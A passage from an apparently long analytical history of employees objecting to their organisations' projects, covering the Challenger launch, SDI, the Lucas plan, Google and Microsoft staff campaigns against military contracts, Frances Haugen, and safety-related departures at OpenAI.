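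NASA's booster managers objected strongly, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer in private. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. One senior manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to recommend launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so his boss in Utah signed it. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members.

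Boisjoly later testified that no engineer in the room had said anything in favour of launching. If so, the people who best understood the problem were united and the launch still went ahead, so a shortage of objectors is not the only reason objections fail.

One reason the engineers failed to stop the Challenger launch is that they presented their evidence poorly. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which included a warm one, so NASA's managers could reply that damage did not depend on temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights and found that seals had been damaged on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be less than half of one per cent. This figure slightly overstates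 the strength of the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the full comparison would have been much harder to dismiss.

The managers also reversed the burden of proof. Normally a contractor had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. Their objections never reached the NASA officials who made the final decision, and they had only a few hours to find someone else to tell. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

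The engineers suffered little for objecting that night, and more for later telling the commission what had happened. Thiokol moved McDonald and Boisjoly away from their previous responsibilities. After pressure from Congress, it put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly, whom some colleagues shunned, went on sick leave within six months and never returned. He sued the company, partly under the False Claims Act, and lost. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months because of the accident, not because of the engineers' objections, and Thiokol kept the contract.

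### Parnas and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", explored ways to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. David Parnas, a software engineer, was paid $1,000 a day to sit on a ten-member panel that advised on the programme's computing. He resigned in June 1985, after spending two weeks writing up the problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* called him the first scientist hired by the SDI office who was known to have quit.

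Parnas did not oppose weapons work in general and had advised the US Navy since the early 1970s. The technical argument in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) is roughly as follows.

1. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in conditions causes a small change in behaviour, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. Software can behave correctly in one state and fail completely in the next, and it has far too many states to test them all.
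2. Programmers therefore make software reliable by using it in realistic conditions and fixing what goes wrong. The Navy even flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter.
3. Nobody could test SDI's software realistically before a nuclear war, and the war would be too short for repairs. The Soviet Union could also change its missiles and decoys in ways the programmers had not foreseen.
4. Mathematical proof would not help, because it can show only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could know that the specification was right.

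This shows that nobody could be confident beforehand that the system would work, though it does not prove that it would fail. That is a serious flaw in a system meant to make nuclear weapons obsolete. A partial defence would require less confidence, and SDI officials said they had never aimed for a perfect one. Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced either way. He later argued in a debate at MIT that the software was feasible, according to Bowyer (2002).

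Parnas's resignation put the software problem on the front page of the New York Times, according to R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*. He testified to Congress in December. In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he said he had expected to lose all his military contracts immediately but had not.

### The pledge to refuse SDI money

In the same months, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started petitions that later merged into one. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They could have refused the money privately, as the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out, so the pledge was mainly a message to Congress and the public.

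By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. By October the organisers counted nearly 7,000 signers. These included nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 top-ranked physics departments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's ‘star wars’*.

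That share is about twice the share of Chicago scientists who signed Szilard's petition in 1945. It is also close to the 54% who called SDI a step in the wrong direction in a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, where 29% disagreed. The poll covered a wider group than the leading departments, but the similar shares suggest that most people who object will act if they have little to lose.

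Many signers probably gave up little, because they worked in fields that SDI was unlikely to fund. Some engineers had more to lose. In November 1985, Physics Today reported an estimate by Cornell's head of electrical engineering that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty were interested in SDI contracts, mostly specialists in areas such as microwaves and particle beams. Signers also faced some risk of punishment. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defence, had told the Senate that he was not keen to fund researchers who spoke out against the department's aims.

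Staff at government and industrial laboratories could not easily take the pledge, because they had little control over who paid for their work and some would have had to resign to refuse SDI money. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) drafted a separate *Open Letter to Congress* for them, which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research and did not commit signers to refuse work. More than 1,600 laboratory scientists had signed by June, many of them working on SDI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Star wars’ under the gun*. By October more than 2,000 people had signed, including former staff. Six of the letter's 14 sponsors described themselves as retired or as former officials, who had less to fear from an employer.

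### Whether the programme slowed

The boycott did not leave SDI short of researchers. By August 1985 academics had submitted almost 2,000 applications for SDI funding, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Star wars’ stirs debate at colleges*. Universities were in any case due to receive only several hundred million dollars over five years, a few per cent of the programme's likely budget. If the scientists slowed SDI, they must have done it mainly through Congress.

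The table shows what the Pentagon had planned to request for missile defence before Reagan's speech, what the administration requested, and what Congress provided. The 1988 request and appropriation come from Time's *Star Wars Hollow Promise*, and the other figures come from Physics Today's *SDI*.

| Fiscal year | Plan before SDI | Request | Appropriation | Share of request granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
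| 1985 | $1.74 billion | $2.00 billion | $1.62 billion | 81% |
| 1986 | $2.10 billion | $4.01 billion | $3.11 billion | 78% |
| 1987 | $2.55 billion | $5.41 billion | $3.53 billion | 65% |
| 1988 | $3.14 billion | $5.8 billion | $3.9 billion | 67% |

Congress slowed SDI's growth but did not shrink the programme. Its 1988 budget was a third less than the administration wanted and about a quarter more than the Pentagon had planned before SDI existed. Because of the cuts, managers shelved space-based lasers and narrowed other research.

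The scientists probably deserve some of the credit. The laboratory staff presented their letter at a news conference with two senators, who had gathered a coalition of 48 to hold the Pentagon's part of the 1987 budget to about $3 billion. Congress settled on $3.2 billion. Time reported that much of the scepticism in Congress came from technical doubts, which politicians could hardly have developed without help from experts.

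But Congress had cut the 1985 request by 19% before the pledge existed. It was also under pressure to reduce the deficit, and the Challenger disaster had raised doubts about any defence that depended on launching so much equipment into space. The scientists probably deepened cuts that Congress would have made anyway.

### The Lucas plan

Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer that did about half of its business with the military, was planning thousands of job cuts in the mid-1970s. Its shop stewards, elected union representatives, asked workers what else they could make with their skills and machines. The plan they published in January 1976 contained about 150 ideas, including heat pumps, wind turbines, kidney machines and a bus that could run on roads and rails. The workers argued that public money would do more good if it paid for these products instead of military contracts, but they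 did not refuse to make anything.

The plan was meant to lower V, the value of the disputed work to the firm, by offering managers another use for the same staff. But the company rejected it and said it would stay in aerospace. Managers may have doubted that the products would make money, and accepting the plan would also have meant letting workers help choose what the company made. The Labour government expressed sympathy but did not force the company to act.

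Lucas dismissed Mike Cooley, one of the plan's leaders, in 1981 and continued its military work. Other firms later made heat pumps and wind turbines in large numbers, though probably not because of the plan.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Fitzgerald | Thiokol engineers | SDI critics | Lucas stewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of evidence | High: costs that others could check | Fairly high, but badly presented | High for a perfect shield, lower for a partial one | Low: untested forecasts of demand |
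| Outside audience | Congress | None before the launch | Congress and the press | Ministers and the press |
| Cost of acting | His job, and 12 years to regain it | Little that night, much more after testifying | Low for most academics, possibly a job for laboratory staff | Dismissal for one leader |
| Replacements | The Air Force abolished his post | A manager signed instead | Almost 2,000 applications | Not tested, as nobody stopped work |
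| Effect | A change in contracting | None before the accident | Slower growth | None at the firm |

Access to the people who controlled the money seems to have mattered most. Fitzgerald and the SDI critics could reach Congress, which paid for the projects. The Thiokol engineers had strong evidence of immediate danger but could reach only managers who wanted to launch. The Lucas stewards reached ministers, who did not use their power over the company. The ability to withdraw labour explains little, because the firms or agencies could replace everyone who refused. Four hand-picked cases can't settle the matter, though, and the demands of Fitzgerald and the SDI critics would also have saved the government money, which may also explain their influence.

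### Why refusals inside defence firms are rarely recorded

None of these objectors was an engineer at a private contractor who openly refused to build a weapon. Such people must exist, but they are hard to find in the records.

One reason is that people who object to weapons can avoid the firms that make them. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reports that computer scientists in the early 1980s knew Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto as a place to work without pressure to seek military funding. A Boston group called High Technology Professionals for Peace helped people find jobs outside defence. If, for illustration, 20% of engineers objected to weapons work and were a tenth as likely as other engineers to take a job at a defence firm, objectors would make up only about 2% of the firm's engineers.

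Those who do join have more to lose. Finn and DuPont note that some Silicon Valley activists with defence jobs risked their security clearances. Losing a clearance can shut an engineer out of most other defence firms, so the personal cost (K) is much larger than losing one job. Secrecy also keeps many staff from learning what a whole project is for, and stops those who do learn from showing evidence to outsiders.

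Many defence staff sincerely agree with the work. In *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job*, published in The Scientist, a scientist who had joined MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1966 to work on missile defence recalled believing that it might help to control the arms race. But staff who stay silent do not always agree. Parnas said that scientists who knew Reagan's version of SDI was unrealistic had repeatedly told him that it was good for their laboratory or company. The 2,000 signatures on the laboratory letter suggest that more staff will speak up when they can do so without refusing work.

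Some refusals have left no trace, because an engineer who asks for a transfer, or gives another reason for leaving, will not appear in any newspaper. The former Lincoln Laboratory scientist thought he "may be the first" to leave the defence establishment to criticise SDI, but he could not know who had left quietly before him.

Self-selection is probably the main reason for the lack of open refusals, because engineers who object to defence work can avoid it before they have to take a risk. An anonymous poll of defence engineers, like the 1945 Chicago poll, could test this. If it found few objectors, self-selection and sincere agreement would explain most of the silence. If it found many, fear and secrecy would matter more. If self-selection is the main reason, open refusal should also be more common at firms that take on military work after hiring their engineers for something else.

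## Staff campaigns against military and government contracts

Google and Microsoft hired most of their engineers to build civilian products, then sold some of the same technology to armed forces. Staff at both companies have protested openly, which is rare at defence contractors. Since 2018, Google's staff have won some campaigns against government contracts and lost others, so differences between companies can't explain these mixed results.

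An early campaign took place at the camera company Polaroid. In 1970 two employees, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, learned that South Africa used Polaroid film for the passbooks that apartheid laws forced black people to carry. They started what Abdalla calls the first anti-apartheid boycott of an American corporation, and asked Polaroid to leave South Africa. The company banned sales to the South African government but kept selling through a local distributor. Williams resigned, and Polaroid fired Hunter. In 1977 the *Boston Globe* published evidence that the distributor had secretly supplied the government, and Polaroid withdrew from South Africa.

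The newspaper story triggered Polaroid's withdrawal, but the story was damaging largely because the company had promised, under pressure from the boycott, not to make such sales. The passbook laws lasted until 1986.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google joined in 2017 without telling most of its staff. According to the AI Now Institute, an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to the project in an internal blog post, and concern then spread among her colleagues.

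Google employees petitioned the company to drop Maven and promise never to build warfare technology. Fortune (2018) reported more than 3,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations, while IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported roughly 4,000 signatures. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees, so by the higher count just under 5% signed, and about one person resigned for every 330 who signed.

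Google first replied that the contract was only a test and that the software flagged images for people to review. In June 2018 it told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

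This was a clear third-level success, but the work went on without Google. Palantir, a data company that sells mainly to governments, took over much of Maven, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on one of its Maven contracts to about $1.3 billion. The Pentagon cancelled the $10 billion contract in 2021 and replaced it with one worth up to $9 billion, split among four companies, including Google.

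### Dragonfly

In August 2018 *The Intercept* revealed that Google was secretly building a search engine for China, called Dragonfly, that would hide results the Chinese government had banned. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness and a say in ethical decisions, and several resigned, including Jack Poulson. Google's privacy staff separately complained that the Dragonfly team had skipped the usual privacy review when it studied searches from a Chinese website that Google owned. Google cut off the team's access to this data, which stalled the project. In July 2019 Google told the US Senate that it had ended Dragonfly.

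Abdalla counts Dragonfly as a success for workers, but they had powerful allies. Vice President Mike Pence and human rights groups publicly called on Google to stop. Insiders contributed most by making the project public, since outsiders could not oppose a project they had never heard of. Whether another company would offer the same service instead hardly mattered, because people in China already used censored search engines such as Baidu.

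### Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. Hundreds of their employees protested in an anonymous letter that October. Israeli officials said the contract barred the companies from withdrawing in response to a boycott or refusing to serve particular government bodies.

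In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and more than 50 in total, some of whom said they had not taken part. The following month about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. They made up about 5% of the lab, roughly the share of Google's workforce that had signed the Maven petition, but Google kept the Nimbus contract.

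In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance work from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the lab, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis later told staff the principles had not changed. Turner describes the new standard as a judgement about whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms.

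If a company has promised not to build weapons, employees can point to a weapon as evidence that it broke the promise. A promise only to weigh benefits against harms is much harder for them to enforce, because managers can say they did the weighing.

### Microsoft's partial cut-off

Microsoft also fired employees who protested its work for the Israeli military, but it later met part of their demands. A group of employees called No Azure for Apartheid wanted the company to stop selling its cloud service, Azure, to the military. Microsoft fired two of them in October 2024 after they held a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza. It fired others in 2025, including Joe Lopez, an engineer who had interrupted a speech by the chief executive. In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

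That August, the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Azure to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered another review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other work for the ministry continued.

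The timing suggests that the press mattered more than the protests. About a year of protest had led to dismissals and a review that cleared the company, whereas the cut-off came seven weeks after the *Guardian* article. Smith credited the newspaper's reporting. But the reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with insiders, so the investigation may not have been possible without employees. The protests may also have made executives take the article more seriously, but we can't tell without a similar exposé at a company that had no protests.

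As at Polaroid, a newspaper showed that a customer was doing something the company had already said it would not allow. The *Guardian* also reported that the intelligence unit had quickly moved its data out of Azure and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The surveillance probably continued if the unit did switch to Amazon.

### The Pentagon's demand in 2026

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Anthropic did not allow the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave the company until the 27th to allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

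The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of the deadline. Anthropic sued, and a judge later described the label as illegal retaliation for the company's speech.

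The dispute led employees elsewhere to demand that their own companies keep the same two limits. The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" began with about 175 signatures from Google employees and nearly 50 from OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder. More than 450 people had soon signed, about half of them by name, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reports nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* describes similar letters from workers at other firms, including Amazon and Microsoft.

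The growth in signatures looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, in which people join once enough others have. But the Pentagon punished Anthropic while the letter was circulating, so many people may have signed because of that news and not because their colleagues had signed.

At OpenAI the protest had some effect. Employees objected to the deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, left. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI kept the contract, and because customers also protested, it is hard to say how much the employees achieved by themselves.

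### Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner's July 2026 essay records in unusual detail how an employee tried to stop a contract. Turner started in January, after federal agents killed two people during an immigration crackdown and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon began to press AI companies, he switched to trying to stop a military deal.

He thought Google would care if a few hard-to-replace people quit, but not if 100 research engineers did. He also saw a weakness in large coalitions. If several senior employees threatened to leave, the company could offer each a retention bonus of perhaps $15 million. Once a few had accepted, the rest would doubt that leaving would achieve anything.

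Turner therefore built his plan around Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of its Gemini AI models. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner's campaign had four main parts.

1. He criticised the Pentagon's demand in an internal discussion channel, where more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He contacted them privately, and about 250 employees soon signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal.
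2. He encouraged Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in court, which Dean did.
3. He took holiday to write a 25-page proposal. It would have banned autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not specific targets. A seven-member body would have reviewed contracts, and AI staff would have learned each year if executives had overruled it.
4. He had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that he lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They never gave him an assessment.

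The heart reactions were a clever way to reveal hidden preferences. Turner could see who agreed with him, and reacting was probably much easier for each person than signing a petition would have been.

Turner also looked for help outside Google. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, agreed at a conference in February to seek a statement from the AI ethics association he helps lead. The association promised to poll its members but never did, and it issued no statement. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration partly explains why so many prominent people did nothing.

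The campaign may have made the Pentagon warier of Google. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report from 18 March that some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven, and that the legal brief had added to their doubts. Turner had recruited Dean and eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the brief. If the report is right, employees can deter a customer even when they fail to persuade their own managers. But a customer worried about staff protests can also insist on a contract that is harder for the firm to leave, as Israel reportedly did with Nimbus.

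Most of this comes from Turner's account alone, and he does not say what Dean told him at lunch. He infers from the weak terms of the final deal that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean may have tried and failed. In August Dean left to start a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner welcomed Dean's departure, but says no public information connects it to the Pentagon.

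### The deal and the resignations

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees published a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents. The organisers argued that nobody outside a classified network could check how the military was using Google's AI. At 4 p.m. the same day, Google signed a deal allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

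The letter eventually reached about 1,000 signatures, or roughly 0.5% of Alphabet's 190,000 employees. That was a tenth of the share who signed the Maven petition. But a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal or the letter, because Google had not announced the contract internally. The share of informed employees who signed must therefore have been higher, by an unknown amount.

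The deal allows any lawful government use. Under its terms, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto the government's decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, one of the two lawyers behind the hypothetical AI whistleblower case, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not.

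Google told Reuters that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It said that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract to staff.

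At least four employees resigned publicly over the next six months. Turner left without another job. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Android phones, resigned in June and called the decision "unavoidable". During his notice period, he refused to work on any AI system that the deal might cover, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'*.

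Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London, joined in 2023 to help make electricity grids more efficient. She stopped working the day after news of the deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she also objected to Nimbus. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had said in April that he was ashamed of the deal, also resigned in October.

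None of these resignations is known to have changed the contract. Turner and Liguori could no longer do their jobs once Google had signed, so they may have left mainly for reasons of conscience.

### The case for serving the military

Some people at these companies think refusing military work would be ethically wrong. Hassabis argues that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail over authoritarian ones. In 2019 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected a staff demand to cancel an army contract for augmented-reality headsets. He said Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. Edward Teller had made a similar argument about the atomic bomb in 1945. One reason to leave such decisions to elected governments is that voters can remove them, which they can't do with Google's research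 staff.

Military AI could also save lives. Better image analysis might help soldiers tell civilians from fighters, and missile defence protects people on the ground. Turner accepts part of this case. His proposal would have allowed missile defence. He thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit, but he signed the April letter because he preferred that limit to none.

The democratic argument is weaker when the law is out of date. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can legally buy data about citizens from brokers and analyse it with AI. A contract that allows all lawful uses may therefore allow something very close to mass surveillance. The Pentagon says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that work without human involvement. If so, it would lose little by accepting a binding limit, though it might still object to letting suppliers set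 the rules.

Hassabis also prefers being involved in decisions to relying on formal rules. Turner replies that Hassabis was involved in April and the contract still contained no binding limits. The terms might have been worse without him, but Turner thinks they were already close to the worst he could have imagined.

Nobody knows how many employees agree with Hassabis. Once managers have signed a contract, employees who support it have little reason to organise a petition. Many of the 99.5% who did not sign the April letter had never heard of it.

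### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

The table compares five campaigns at Google. The figure for police contracts comes from The Turing Way, an online research handbook.

| Campaign | Signatures | Political setting | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | No punishment for leaving | Let the contract lapse |
| Dragonfly, 2018 | About 1,400 | US politicians opposed the project | Ended it |
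| Police contracts, 2020 | More than 1,100 | Mass protests against the police | Kept selling |
| Nimbus, from 2021 | Hundreds | Little US pressure to leave | Kept the contract and fired protesters |
| Classified deal, 2026 | More than 600 on the day of signing | The government had punished a company that refused | Signed |

Contract value looks like a weaker explanation for Google's decisions after the 2026 deal, even though Nimbus was worth far more than Maven. Google's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, or about 0.05% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Emails leaked in 2018 showed that managers expected Maven to grow to as much as $250 million a year, and Google also gave up its chance at the $10 billion cloud contract. Google may expect much larger military contracts in future, but the money at stake in 2026 was probably no greater than in 2018.

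Other companies were ready to do the work in both years, but by 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was following industry practice. Employees also had less reason to think Google's refusal would keep AI out of classified systems. Turner hoped that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might refuse together, but that became much harder once OpenAI had signed. Competition can also help employees, because a researcher who objects to Google's contracts can take a job at Anthropic. Several leading Google researchers left for competitors in 2026, though not necessarily because of the company's Pentagon work.

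Google could leave Maven by letting the contract expire, while leaving Nimbus might have meant breaking the contract. This helps explain why Google kept Nimbus, but not why it signed a new agreement in 2026, when it was free to refuse.

Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Project Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position. That is probably true of most engineers, but AI researchers were still in demand, and the 2026 campaign failed even though DeepMind's researchers were prominent in it. The campaign is an imperfect test of how much the job market matters because, as far as anyone knows, no group of researchers threatened to leave together. In 2020, more than two years before the big layoffs, Google also refused to stop selling to the police.

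Political pressure increased what Google could lose by refusing the Pentagon's terms in 2026 (V in the firm's inequality), even though the contract itself was small. When Google dropped Maven, it lost little beyond future contracts and some goodwill in Washington. In 2026, it had just seen the Pentagon try to cut off a competitor for refusing the same terms, and Turner points out that it also had other government contracts and antitrust cases to worry about. On Dragonfly, political pressure ran the other way, since politicians and staff both wanted Google to stop.

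Management may have learned from earlier campaigns how to limit later ones. Laura Nolan says that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Google also negotiated the 2026 deal without telling most of its staff. This explanation fits the small number of signatures. It can also explain why management refused staff demands, such as those over police contracts and Nimbus, before the Pentagon made its threats.

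Political pressure is probably the main reason Google signed in 2026, while management's experience better explains why the protest stayed so small. Google has not accepted every military project, though. Turner notes that it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. If a future government stopped punishing companies that refuse and Google still ignored its staff, that would suggest the lessons its managers learned from Maven mattered more than the threats of 2026.

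## Safety disputes at Facebook and the AI companies

Unlike the staff who opposed selling to the military, some employees have objected to the product itself because they thought it harmed its users or might escape human control. Most of the best-known cases at AI companies come from OpenAI. Facebook is a useful comparison because Frances Haugen had a large collection of internal documents, which few objectors at AI companies have had.

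Haugen worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, which dealt with election misinformation and similar problems. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the SEC, and testified to the Senate that October. The documents included research in which Facebook's staff had found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Facebook replied that the newspaper had exaggerated the findings of small studies.

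Much of this material was on an internal network that most of Facebook's roughly 60,000 employees could search, though probably few had read it. Haugen risked less than most of them would have, because she had already left and had savings from cryptocurrency.

Two weeks after the first articles, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. This was a third-level change, but 44 state attorneys general had already asked the company to drop the plan. YouTube and TikTok already had versions for young children, so the pause did not keep children off such services. Facebook also closed some internal discussion groups on safety to staff who did not work on the subject, so fewer employees could see and disclose that material as Haugen had.

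Haugen also testified to the British and European parliaments. Britain and the European Union later passed laws on online safety, but both had published drafts before she spoke. In the United States, the Senate passed a children's safety bill in 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Her evidence probably did more to help politicians who already wanted to act than to persuade the others.

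### Leaving to start Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020 after disagreements about the company's direction, including how it handled safety. Several senior colleagues followed, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021. They made no public demand of OpenAI. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision for a company is unproductive, and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust.

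Anthropic's founders gave up good jobs at OpenAI, but by May 2021 they had raised $124 million. OpenAI kept building larger models after they left, so their exit led to two companies doing that work.

It is hard to say whether that made AI safer. Anthropic gave safety researchers another place to work, and in 2026 it refused terms from the Pentagon that its competitors accepted. But it gave OpenAI a strong rival, and competition makes it harder for any lab to slow down. The rivalry also gives staff at both companies less reason to object (a lower G in the decision inequality).

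### The letter for Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days. Most of the old board left, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports that the three directors who lost their seats had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work.

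This action involved a larger share of a company's staff than any other in this history, and it succeeded almost completely. OpenAI would have been worth very little without its employees, so the directors stood to lose far more by holding out (D, T and R in the firm's inequality) than they could gain.

But the staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Suppose an employee had $1 million of shares to sell and thought the dismissal had cut the chance of a sale from 90% to 40%. Doing nothing would then cost her $500,000 on average. Most employees who object stand to lose money by acting, but she had a financial reason to act.

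Many employees also trusted Altman, or thought the board had behaved badly and explained its decision poorly. The letter doesn't show how many people signed for each reason. The last few hundred signatures are especially hard to interpret, because by then anyone who had not signed would have stood out. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, backed the dismissal and then signed the letter against it.

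The episode shows that AI staff have enormous leverage when nearly all of them agree. It is weak evidence that they could use that leverage to make a lab more cautious, because a demand to delay a profitable product would divide them and could lower the value of their shares.

### The safety teams in 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its researchers elsewhere in the company.

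Others left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April, told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that departures over a few months had left only about 16 by August. These figures are his estimate, and he could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. He said nobody had coordinated the departures and described them as "people sort of individually giving up".

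OpenAI responded mainly by setting up a Safety and Security Committee, which Altman would help to lead (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Holmes pointed out that this seemed to put more power directly under Altman. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist from outside the company who had joined the board in August, became chair. This made the committee more independent, but it came after months of criticism from politicians and the press as well as the resignations.

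OpenAI lost half of the staff who researched future superintelligence, a high share compared with the other cases, but the 14 people who left had little leverage. The company's most profitable work did not depend on their research, so losing them did little harm in the short run. Managers might have tried much harder to keep them if they had been running the training of OpenAI's next model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in a memo that foreign intelligence services might be able to get into OpenAI's systems, and the company later fired him. A spokesperson said the dismissal was unrelated to the memo, according to Digital Trends.

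### Kokotajlo's equity

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, even though he stood to lose vested equity worth nearly $2 million, which was most of his family's wealth (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

If he thought there was an even chance of losing the money, his expected loss was about $1 million. Few others in this history knowingly risked so much. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook fired in 2020, turned down $64,000 in severance pay rather than sign a similar agreement.

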